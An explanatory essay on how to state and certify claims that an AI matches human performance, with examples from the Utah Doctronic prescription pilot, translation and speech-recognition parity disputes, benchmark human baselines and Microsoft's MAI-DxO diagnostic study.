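# How to state and certify the claim that an AI matches human performance

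## What it means to claim that an AI matches people

A parity claim is a statement that an AI system performs a task at least as well as a stated group of people. Developers make such claims about translating news, answering exam questions, drafting legal letters, renewing prescriptions and driving cars. People are the natural comparison because they already do the work and the law often reserves it for people with a licence, so anyone who wants software to take over has to argue that it will do no worse. AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems) also often use human performance as their main point of reference, a habit that *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) criticises. United Nations rules adopted in June 2026 make the same comparison, requiring a driverless car to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for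 driverless vehicles*.

### Who relies on parity claims

A prescription service in Utah shows how many parties can depend on one such claim. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic, a medical chatbot company, to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, with a physician checking every renewal at first. Normally only licensed professionals may renew prescriptions, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive rules for a trial. In its proposal, attached to the office's *Draft Agreement* (2026), Doctronic reported comparing its AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of consultations, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. Doctronic concluded that its AI could achieve "comparable clinical decision-making to human providers".

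State officials said this analysis helped inform their decision, Medical Economics (2026) reported. Doctronic also bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI, so an insurer now has a financial stake in how the system compares with a doctor. Courts may have to consider that comparison next. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet decided whether the company is liable for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

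Doctors were less persuaded. Several experts told Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that they did not oppose AI prescribing but wanted it to meet standards akin to those for physicians. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the program immediately, arguing that every refill calls for a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and drug interactions. According to Doctronic's proposal, however, clinicians often renew a prescription without contacting the patient, or run through a standard set of questions. Both accounts may well be accurate, since the board describes how doctors ought to handle refills and Doctronic describes how they often do. An AI could therefore match common practice and still fall well short of the standard the board describes.

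The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said the program was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician still reviewed every refill. That claim is about a physician and an AI working together. It gives little reason to think that the AI would meet the standard with only random checks on its output, as the pilot's last phase would allow.

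Buyers are in a weaker position than regulators because few can run their own tests. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer and had hired no attorneys to check its output. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 bars the company from advertising that a service performs like a professional unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". The term covers tests and studies conducted objectively by qualified people, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The company must also keep any results that contradict its advertising.

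Commercial contracts can also depend on a parity claim. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property were once set to last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that equals people across most kinds of work. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Under contract terms quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the panel's decision could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods before 2030. Six months later the companies dropped the test, and a new agreement made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

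### How loosely people have used "human-level"

Machine translation has the best-documented history of such claims. In 2018 Microsoft announced human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Its paper, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores bilingual judges gave to machine and human translations, and warned that the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined the result and found no parity once it accounted for each text's original language, the judges' proficiency and the context around each sentence. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) retested systems from a 2019 competition. For German into English, the test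 set had two human translations, and the claim of parity held only against the worse one. Tests of language understanding have similar problems. The best systems beat the human score on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, but *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that on almost every task the people had answered only a small part of the questions given to the machines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) concluded that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on which people took it.

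### What certification adds

The FTC's order leaves the evidence with the company, whereas certification requires an outsider to judge it. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000:2020 defines certification as third-party attestation, as quoted in the *Certification* entry from Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project. Gaia-X's *Attestation* entry defines attestation as issuing a statement "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated". A developer that attests to its own product makes a declaration rather than a certification. The standard notes that an attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee, so a certificate does not settle who pays when a certified system does harm.

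A certifier therefore needs written requirements that some possible result would fail. Two Utah agreements differ on this point. Doctronic promised "clinical equivalency" with ordinary care and listed what it would measure, including how often reviewing physicians agreed with the AI, but its proposal gave no figure it had to reach. Legion, which renews psychiatric prescriptions under a separate agreement, must show more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

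Doctronic's early results show why the missing number matters. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended over the first five months. When the first physician withheld approval and asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and counting approval by either raised the figure to 97%. The second review could only raise the figure, because it covered only renewals the first physician had held back. Both figures would miss Legion's opening threshold, but under Doctronic's own agreement they are neither a pass nor a fail. The reviewers were also Doctronic's physicians, and the state has since started an independent review.

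### The general form of a parity claim

A parity claim that an outsider can test has the following form. Over a stated mix of cases, the AI's expected loss is at most the comparison group's expected loss plus a margin, and the test supports this at a stated level of confidence. Expected loss means the average harm that errors do per case. To find it, take each type of error, multiply how often it occurs by how much it counts, and add up the results. With error types numbered 1 to k:

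L(AI, D) = w₁ × f₁(AI, D) + … + wₖ × fₖ(AI, D)

L(H, D) = w₁ × f₁(H, D) + … + wₖ × fₖ(H, D)

The claim is then:

L(AI, D) ≤ L(H, D) + δ, with confidence 1 − α

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D | Task distribution | The mix of cases the claim covers, with how often each kind occurs |
| H | Comparison group | The people whose performance the AI is supposed to match |
| f | Frequency | The share of cases in which the AI, or the people, make a given type of error, judged against a reference answer |
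| w | Severity weight | How much one type of error counts relative to another |
| L | Expected loss | Weight times frequency, summed over all error types; L(H, D), as measured on the test, is the human baseline |
| δ | Non-inferiority margin | The largest shortfall that still counts as matching, fixed before the test |
| 1 − α | Confidence | A system whose true shortfall exceeds δ should pass the test with a probability of at most α |

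Few published claims fill in every row. Microsoft's definition of translation parity had no margin, which made parity easier to claim with a smaller test, because a smaller test is less likely to find a significant difference. The general form requires the developer to show that any shortfall is below δ, which is harder with a small test.

Doctronic's 99.2% leaves other rows empty. The figure describes urgent-care consultations, but the permission concerned prescription renewals, so D is different. It also takes the clinician's decision as the reference answer, so the clinicians score perfectly by construction, mistakes they share with the AI are not counted, and the AI loses a point whenever it is right and they are wrong. This last case is not rare, since expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of the consultations in which the diagnoses differed.

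Severity weights are the row that developers most often leave implicit. In the Utah pilot, the AI can err by renewing a prescription that it should have referred to a doctor, or by referring one that it could safely have renewed. Reviewing physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and such refusals delay patients but rarely harm their health. Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to grade disagreements between the AI and its supervising clinicians. The grades that came up were "no risk", "minor risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page. These grades rank errors by severity, but to add the errors up, someone still has to decide how many minor ones weigh as much as one serious one.

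### An example: sorting patient messages

Suppose a health service receives 10,000 patient messages a day and sorts them by urgency. Its staff missort 200 of them, while an AI missorts 100. If every missort has a weight of 1, the expected loss per message is 0.02 for the staff and 0.01 for the AI, so the AI meets the standard even with a margin of zero.

An assessor should not sign yet. The two totals leave a good deal open:

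- Which staff made the 200 errors? Experienced nurses and newly hired clerks would produce different figures, and so might the same nurse at the start and at the end of a night shift.
- Did the AI and the staff sort the same messages, in the mix that the service really receives? Has the developer changed the AI since?
- Who decided that a message was in the wrong pile? If one senior nurse supplied the reference answers, some of the "errors" may be hers.
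- In which direction did the errors go? A routine message marked urgent wastes a few minutes of a doctor's time, whereas a report of chest pain marked routine may cost a life. With half as many errors, the AI loses its lead once its average missort does more than twice the harm of the staff's average missort.
- How many days of counting lie behind the totals, and how far behind the staff could the AI fall before the service would turn it down?

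### What an expected loss leaves out

Even if the assessor gets good answers to all of these questions and the AI still comes out ahead, it may be the worse choice, partly because of volume. A critic of the Utah pilot argued that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale, Fortune (2026) reported. The general form doesn't account for scale, because it measures loss per case. If the AI makes writing to the health service so easy that messages rise from 10,000 to 25,000 a day, its 1% error rate produces 250 missorts a day, more than the staff ever made.

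The form also doesn't capture whether failures coincide. An AI that missorts 100 messages every day has the same expected loss as one that sorts perfectly for 99 days and then, after a faulty update, missorts all 10,000 messages on the hundredth. The service can probably handle 100 missorted messages a day, but it may have no way to handle 10,000 in a single day.

The frequencies also don't show whether anyone can catch the errors, because they count each missort when it is made. A clerk who hesitates over a message can ask the nurse at the next desk, who may spot the mistake before it does any harm. If an AI misfiles the same message with no sign of doubt, nobody has a reason to check it. An assessor can partly correct for this within the form by setting each severity weight to the harm that remains after the usual checks. The weights for the AI and the staff will then differ, even for the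 same type of error.

Weighting errors by severity doesn't account for failures that happen together. Each weight applies to a single error, but the harm on the hundredth day depends on how many messages were missorted at once. A claim that covers such days needs a separate condition, such as a limit on the number of missorts in any single hour.

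## Choosing and measuring the people to be matched

Whether an AI scores above, level with or below people on a test can depend on who the people are. Suppose eight of the health service's staff each sort the same 100 patient messages. The three clerks get 76, 79 and 82 right, and the five nurses get 86, 88, 90, 92 and 95. The AI gets 90. The table compares the AI's score with five versions of "human performance". All the figures are invented.

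| Comparison group | Human baseline | The AI, with 90, is |
|---|---|---|
| Average member of staff, clerks and nurses together | 86 | above |
| Median nurse | 90 | level |
| Best nurse | 95 | below |
| Five nurses voting on each message | 96 | below |
| Idealised nurse, always as accurate as the best nurse is when fresh | 98 | below |

A developer who can choose the comparison group after seeing the scores can usually find one that the AI matches. The developer therefore has to name the group in the claim before the test.

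### Which people to choose

The right group depends on whom the AI would replace. If clerks and nurses share the sorting today, their average score is 86, and an AI that scores 90 would make fewer mistakes than the service makes now. If the service has promised that a nurse will read every message, the clerks no longer belong in the comparison, and the AI only equals the nurses' average. The best nurse scores 95 but can't read 10,000 messages a day, so an AI that scores lower may still improve the service. A vote among five nurses is a fair standard where several people check each case. The idealised nurse doesn't exist, so an assessor has to build that score from assumptions. The competent and careful driver in the UN rules is a similar legal standard.

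Published tests differ in the same way. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) counts how many actions players need in interactive games whose rules they must work out for themselves. It gives three human reference points. The lowest estimates how many actions a player who already understood the game would need. The next combines the fewest actions that anyone took on each level, so it may not match any one player's performance. The official human baseline is the upper median, which is the middle count, or the higher of the two middle counts when the number of players is even. According to *VISTA* (2026), which tested an AI system on these games, the median covers only first-time players who completed the level. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player rather than a typical person.

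A "best expert" baseline depends heavily on how many experts the developer could afford. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments for AI research in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, reaching the same scores in less than half the computing time. That is harder than beating the average expert, particularly because the model's result is an average over its runs while the human result is the best attempt. But it is still far from beating the best researchers in the field. If scores reflect skill alone, the best of n people drawn at random outperforms, on average, n/(n + 1) of the group they came from. That is two thirds of the group for the best of two people, three quarters for the best of three, and 99% for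 the best of 99.

When people work in teams, evaluators must also decide how to combine the teams' answers. In Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts worked in eight teams on 23 hard problems. The AI model o4-mini, which led the benchmark at the time of the 2025 contest, beat the average team but lost to all the teams combined, where a problem counted as solved if any team solved it. Combining the results this way gives people eight attempts at each problem and assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. A hospital or translation agency that wanted to use such a group would need a way to identify the right answer.

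### People who do the job and people who are easy to recruit

Developers often test whoever is available. *VISTA* lists the people whose performance served as the human reference for several benchmarks of games and visual puzzles. One benchmark tested two computer science graduate students, another tested 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree, and a third tested 106 people hired through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies. Nobody plays these games for a living, so no group is a much better standard than another. Prescribing and translating are done by professionals, so testing more convenient people instead changes what it means to claim that an AI matches human performance.

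The choice of listeners matters especially when speech is hard to understand. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a speech recogniser built for one Czech speaker with impaired speech and a surgical airway in the neck. Eight Czech speakers who did not know the person tried to transcribe short recordings. They made more errors than there were characters to transcribe, which is possible because letters they added also counted as errors. Almost any working system would look superhuman against that baseline, but the best human listener did significantly better than the recogniser. If a device is meant to help this speaker talk to carers, its accuracy should be compared with theirs.

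Specialists may also refuse to take part. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a study of people who mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings, reports that a significant number of experts declined, mainly because they feared losing their jobs to AI and giving away expert knowledge. Those who agree may differ from those who refuse, for instance in how busy they are or how much they trust AI, and a developer can't correct for this without knowing who refused and why.

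Even "expert" is a broad category. In *SciPredict* (2026), which asks participants to predict the results of scientific experiments, about three quarters of the human participants held doctorates, and the organisers gave each participant questions from their own field. Without that matching, a chemist's wrong guesses about biology would have counted as expert error. *AwarenessBench* (2026) instead tested three groups of 12 people: high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers. Separate groups let readers choose the comparison that suits their purpose, although 12 people is a small sample for describing any of these populations.

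### Measuring the baseline

After naming a group, the developer samples from it. Ideally, everyone in the group has a known chance of selection, including night staff, part-timers and people at smaller hospitals. In practice, developers use volunteers and can at most compare them with the whole group on things like experience and place of work.

The number of people matters separately from the number of test cases. If a single nurse sorts 10,000 messages, we learn a great deal about that nurse but little about nurses in general. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% confidence interval for the group's average extends about 13 points either side of the measured value with four people, about 3 points with 25, and less than 2 points with 100.

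Training and selection can raise a human baseline without anyone saying so. For most tasks in SuperGLUE, the language test on which machines overtook people, the organisers hired online workers, gave them practice questions, and kept only those who scored at or above the median. Five of these workers then answered each test question, and "human performance" is the score of their majority answers. On another SuperGLUE task, about the meanings of words, it is the average of individual scores. The benchmark combined these different measures into one overall human score, and Declerck and colleagues objected to the mixture.

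Pay matters because bored or hurried people make avoidable mistakes. Declerck and colleagues found that SuperGLUE's workers earned from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, depending on the task. On one reading task with undisclosed pay, people got 18.2% of yes-or-no judgements wrong. Declerck and colleagues thought low pay might explain this, but they could not test it because nobody had repeated the task with better-paid people. Jaffe and Sherburn, by contrast, paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field before starting. Organisers of online studies often add attention checks, simple questions that anyone reading carefully will get right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) excluded four of its 424 participants because of these checks. Such checks catch people who aren't reading at all, but they can't show whether the rest tried as hard as they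 would at work.

Time limits also affect the human baseline. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, asked workers to spend one minute on each question, while the FrontierMath teams had four and a half hours for 23 problems. A fair baseline gives people the time they would have on the job. Less time lowers the baseline, and unusually generous limits can raise it above the quality of work that customers would receive.

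The average also doesn't show how far individuals differ. In the invented example, an AI that scores 90 beats five of the eight members of staff, ties with one and loses to two, which is more useful to the service than knowing it is "four points above average". Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every participant's answers so others can recalculate the baseline and see the gap between the best and worst participants.

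Some developers skip the measurement and assume that people would agree with the answer key. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave questions from nine AI benchmarks to 117 online participants, who agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% that guessing would give. An AI with a perfect score on that task would differ from most people, and a developer who assumed a human score of 100% would set the baseline far too high. Ying and colleagues chose partly subjective tasks such as humour and moral judgement, where disagreement is expected, so their figures probably don't apply to arithmetic or spelling.

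### How published baselines compare with the advice

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, recommends how to design, run and report a human baseline. Its recommendations draw on research into measurement and on the methods psychologists, economists and political scientists use to compare groups of people. The paper also provides a checklist and applies it to 115 published baselines for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

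The position paper concluded that most comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies had tested too few people. Others had in effect given people and AI different tasks but reported both results under one name. The paper also found the documentation too thin to support firm conclusions about who had performed better. Thin documentation doesn't prove that a baseline is wrong, since a careful team may have left out the details. But the effect on certification is much the same, because an outsider can't rely on care that nobody recorded.

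*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for reporting tests of whether an AI has dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Developers often compare the AI with "experts", which could mean anyone from a biology graduate to a weapons specialist. For each item in a report, STREAM sets a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit.

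| Item | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | How many took part and their qualifications; for experts, also their field and their education or professional experience | How the developer recruited them, including anything likely to bias the sample |
| Their scores | Suitable summary statistics, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences between the people's test and the AI's |
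| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available, such as internet access | What motivated people to do well, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems during the test |

All of this must appear in the developer's report on the model, even if someone else measured the baseline. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample texts to show what they wanted. In one, 15 invented experts score 62% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. An AI that scored 70% would beat that average, but because 70% is within the interval, the developer couldn't conclude that the AI was better than experts in general.

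*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading AI models with the STREAM standard and found noticeable gaps. STREAM came out after the developers wrote those reports, so the comparison shows normal practice at the time rather than violations of the standard.

STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could test five tired students, describe them fully and still earn full credit. It is also meant for safety reports rather than parity claims. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a baseline from poorly motivated people makes an AI look more dangerous than it is. In a claim made to win a licence or a customer, the same baseline makes the AI look better than it is. A certifier therefore has more reason than a reader of safety reports to set requirements for the baseline itself, such as a minimum number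 of people and pay close to professional wages.

### How the human error rate on telephone speech changed

Speech recognition shows how much a human baseline can change when someone remeasures it. Researchers had long tested their systems on recorded American telephone calls from Switchboard, where strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, where friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. For years the accepted human figure was 4%. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced it to a citation of a "personal communication" with no supporting data.

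The Microsoft team measured the human error rate themselves. The company already sent recordings to a commercial transcription vendor every week, and one week the researchers added the test calls "without further comment". As usual, one person transcribed each call and a second corrected the result. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the company declared human parity.

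IBM measured human performance again within months, working with the transcription company Appen (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*). Appen picked four people for the quality of their earlier work. Three transcribed the calls independently, and the fourth checked all three versions.

| Word error rate, % | Switchboard | CallHome |
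|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor, ordinary work | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1 → 5.6 | 8.7 → 7.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3 → 5.1 | 6.9 → 6.8 |
| IBM's transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7 → 5.2 | 8.0 → 7.6 |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |

IBM used its best transcriber's checked transcripts as the human baseline, so the error rates to match became 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. By that measure, neither Microsoft nor IBM had reached parity on either set. Choosing the best of three transcribers explains only a small part of the revision, because the three checked transcripts average 5.3% and 7.4%. On Switchboard the result is close, and Microsoft's system beats one of IBM's transcribers if the unchecked transcripts are used. On CallHome both systems beat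 Microsoft's vendor but lose to all three of IBM's transcribers, even before checking.

Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, replied for Microsoft. IBM's transcribers knew about the experiment, had studied the conventions of the reference transcripts and, by Microsoft's estimate, had gone through the recordings 12 to 18 times in all. They could also listen to whole conversations, whereas Microsoft's vendor had received the calls in short pieces. Stolcke and Droppo called human accuracy "a moving target". They argued that a larger team that discussed its disagreements would presumably do better still, so somebody has to decide how much human effort to allow.

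A customer deciding whether to replace a transcription service needs Microsoft's figure, which describes the transcripts a business would ordinarily buy. A researcher asking whether machines understand speech as well as people can needs IBM's, which describes what selected people can do when they know the result matters. Microsoft explained its method in the paper, but the title claimed "human parity" without indicating that the claim covered only ordinary commercial work.

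Later measurements widened the range again. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct mistakes in the reference transcripts and rescored people and machines. A newer IBM research system had a word error rate of 2.3%. Four paid human services gave baselines from 4.3% to 13%, a difference of about a factor of three. Both extremes came from one company, TranscribeMe, which charged $2.75 a minute for a "verbatim" transcript and $0.79 for a "first draft". The words in the first draft were almost as reliable as those in the verbatim transcript, but it left out many more. It also lacked speaker labels and needed a slightly different scoring method, so the gap between the two isn't exact.

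By late November 2026 the best systems had error rates of 1.7% to 2.0%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The leaderboard doesn't use the Switchboard recordings and has no human baseline, so it doesn't show by how much machines now beat people. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 has an error rate of 2.2% on the leaderboard, but between 30% and 36% on the more difficult multi-speaker recordings in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026). People would surely do worse on those recordings too, but without a baseline we can't tell how much worse. On American religious radio, *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) found that a machine's transcripts differed from a human reference in 5.14% of words, while the transcripts of two people who worked on the same clips differed in 2.57%. The best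 error rates are thus well below the old human figures for Switchboard, but a particular system can still do worse than people on other kinds of speech.

### Baselines that age

McCaslin and colleagues favour human baselines partly because people change more slowly than AI models do. This holds only while people keep working in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Some of the rise may be because mathematicians have become more open about using AI. Even so, mathematicians tested in 2025 are no longer quite the same comparison group as mathematicians working in late 2026.

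Studies from 2026 differ on how much AI help human participants may use. *AwarenessBench* banned AI tools. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* let participants consult AI if they did not rely on it exclusively. Jaffe and Sherburn's experts had to design experiments and interpret the results without AI, but an AI model, Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for them, as it did for the AI systems under test. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave their human baseline Opus 4.8's release date so that they could place it in the sequence of models.

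For someone choosing between an AI and a person, the relevant comparison is usually with whoever would do the work today, using today's tools. Once nurses sort messages with AI help, an old comparison with unaided nurses no longer shows what the service would gain or lose by removing the nurses. But a comparison with aided nurses depends on which AI they use. If they use the system under test and mostly accept its suggestions, the comparison comes close to measuring the AI against itself.

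An unaided baseline becomes harder to collect as AI use spreads. Participants who work from home can ask a chatbot despite a ban, and people who have worked with AI for years may have lost practice at working without it. If their unaided scores fall, an AI could pass a new test without having improved. A certifier can guard against this by dating each baseline, recording which AI tools participants used, and keeping the older unaided scores as a minimum. The AI would then have to match both the people who do the job now and those who did it before AI arrived.

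## Fixing the tasks, the working conditions and the model version

A well-chosen comparison group is of little use if the test contains easier cases than the job, or if the people and the AI work under different conditions. Take the health service again, where staff missort 200 of 10,000 messages a day and the AI missorts 100. Suppose that 9,000 of the messages are routine, such as a request for a repeat prescription, and 1,000 are complex, such as a list of new symptoms from someone with diabetes. The errors might divide like this:

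| Kind of message | Messages a day | Staff missort | AI missorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 160 (1.8%) | 30 (0.3%) |
| Complex | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 70 (7%) |
| All | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 100 (1%) |

The AI does much better than the staff on routine messages and clearly worse on complex ones. It does better overall only because nine in ten messages are routine.

### When a different mix reverses the result

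Call the share of complex messages p, and assume that the staff and the AI keep the same error rates on each kind of message whatever the mix. Their errors per message are then:

Staff: (1 − p) × 160/9,000 + p × 40/1,000

AI: (1 − p) × 30/9,000 + p × 70/1,000

The AI's error rate is 1.44 percentage points lower than the staff's on routine messages (130/9,000) and 3 points higher on complex ones (30/1,000). If p is the share of messages that are complex, the two make the same number of errors when (1 − p) × 130/9,000 = p × 30/1,000, which gives p = 0.325. When more than 32.5% of messages are complex, the staff make fewer errors. At 40%, the AI would missort 300 messages in 10,000 and the staff about 267.

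A service can cross that line even if the AI doesn't change. If patients started using an online form for repeat prescriptions and only 1,000 routine messages a day remained, half of all messages would be complex. The AI would then missort about 73 messages a day and the staff about 58. The AI would still be certified, and the original test figures would still be correct.

The assumption of constant error rates may be wrong. Staff who see more complex messages might get better at them with practice, or tire sooner. An assessor should treat 32.5% as a warning level and measure again well before the service reaches it.

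### Writing the task distribution into the claim

The developer first has to say which cases are in scope, using a rule that someone can apply when a case arrives. Doctronic's permission in Utah covers a list of drugs, so anyone can check whether a request is in scope. "Complex messages" is a worse boundary because someone has to read and understand a message to tell whether it qualifies. The rule also has to cover cases that the AI declines. If the AI may pass difficult messages to a nurse, its error rate covers only the messages it kept, and the staff's error rate should cover those same messages.

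The developer then specifies how often each kind of message occurs, ideally using the service's own records over a period long enough to include a winter flu season. The test doesn't need the same mix of messages. A random sample of 500 would contain about 50 complex ones, on which the AI would make three or four errors and the staff two, too few to tell their error rates apart. The developer can instead test 500 complex messages, with 35 expected errors for the AI and 20 for the staff, and then weight the error rates for each kind of message by how often that kind occurs. Researchers who compare robotaxis with human drivers similarly adjust human crash rates to the streets where the robotaxis drive.

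Some groups need their own result as well as being counted in the average. Patients writing in a second language might send only 3% of the messages, so an AI could do badly on those messages with little effect on its average. The developer should name such groups before the test, choosing those for whom the AI could plausibly do worse or for whom a mistake would do unusual harm. Intuition is a poor guide to where an AI will do worse. Google's medical system AMIE outperformed physicians on the difficult cases in a set of questions about medicines, according to Nature Asia (2026), which is the reverse of the pattern in the sorting example.

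### Sentences and whole documents

The conditions of a test can change its result even when the cases stay the same. In an early example from machine translation, Microsoft announced in 2018 that its system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news, using judges who scored each sentence separately. Later that year, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's translations and human ones, showing some of them single sentences and others whole articles.

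When the translators judged how well single sentences conveyed the meaning, they preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that chance could explain. When they judged whole articles on meaning, they preferred the human version 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. They preferred the human version for fluency in both cases, by a wider margin for whole articles.

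Neither translation had changed, but reading whole articles revealed errors that can't be seen in a single sentence. In one article, the machine gave the same mobile app three different English names. Each name was acceptable in its own sentence, but someone reading the whole article might have thought there were three apps. People read news as whole articles, so the second test was closer to the task that Microsoft's title seemed to describe.

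The yearly competition of the Conference on Machine Translation started showing judges more of the surrounding text in 2019. The choice of judges also affected the results. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues asked professional translators to mark the errors in leading entries from the 2020 competition, with the full document in view. The professionals clearly preferred human translations and ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers who had judged the competition.

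Large language models have since greatly improved machine translation, and the organisers have responded with broader and harder tests. Their 2024 report, subtitled "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet", covered 11 language pairs and several kinds of text. The 2025 subtitle was "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". A parity claim for translation today would therefore have to state the languages, the kinds of text and how much of each text the judges saw.

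### What the doctors could look up

Diagnosis involves more conditions than translation, because a doctor chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) built a test around those choices from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. They reduced each case to an opening of two or three sentences, and the doctor or AI had to ask for everything else. A language model with the full case file provided only the information requested. If the doctor or AI ordered a test that the journal hadn't reported, the model invented a plausible result, because "not available" would have hinted that they were investigating the wrong thing.

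Microsoft's system, MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. With OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, MAI-DxO diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of the cases correctly, depending on how much it could spend on tests.

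For the human baseline, 21 general physicians from the United States and Britain worked on the 56 most recent cases. They had a median of 12 years' experience and no time limit, and they averaged just under 12 minutes a case. They got 19.9% right, and the best of them got 41%. Microsoft had barred them from using search engines, language models and other online medical sources, which was reasonable because the cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The 19.9% therefore describes what these doctors could do from memory, whereas doctors at work look things up.

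In the peer-reviewed version, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Access to references cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47, so the ban accounts for only part of the gap. The 2025 paper could report that the AI was four times as accurate as physicians, but it was a little over twice as accurate when physicians could look things up.

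Microsoft's physicians also had no specialists or colleagues to ask, whereas a general physician who can't solve such a case would ordinarily refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues asked whether AI systems should be compared with single doctors or with "entire hospital-like teams". That depends on whom the AI would replace. In a large hospital it would replace the team, but in a remote clinic it may replace a single general physician.

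The cases also limit the claim. The journal picks hard, instructive cases, and Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. They therefore couldn't measure how often the AI finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease, and that a system catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would raise about 50 false alarms, none of which would show up in a test made up entirely of sick patients.

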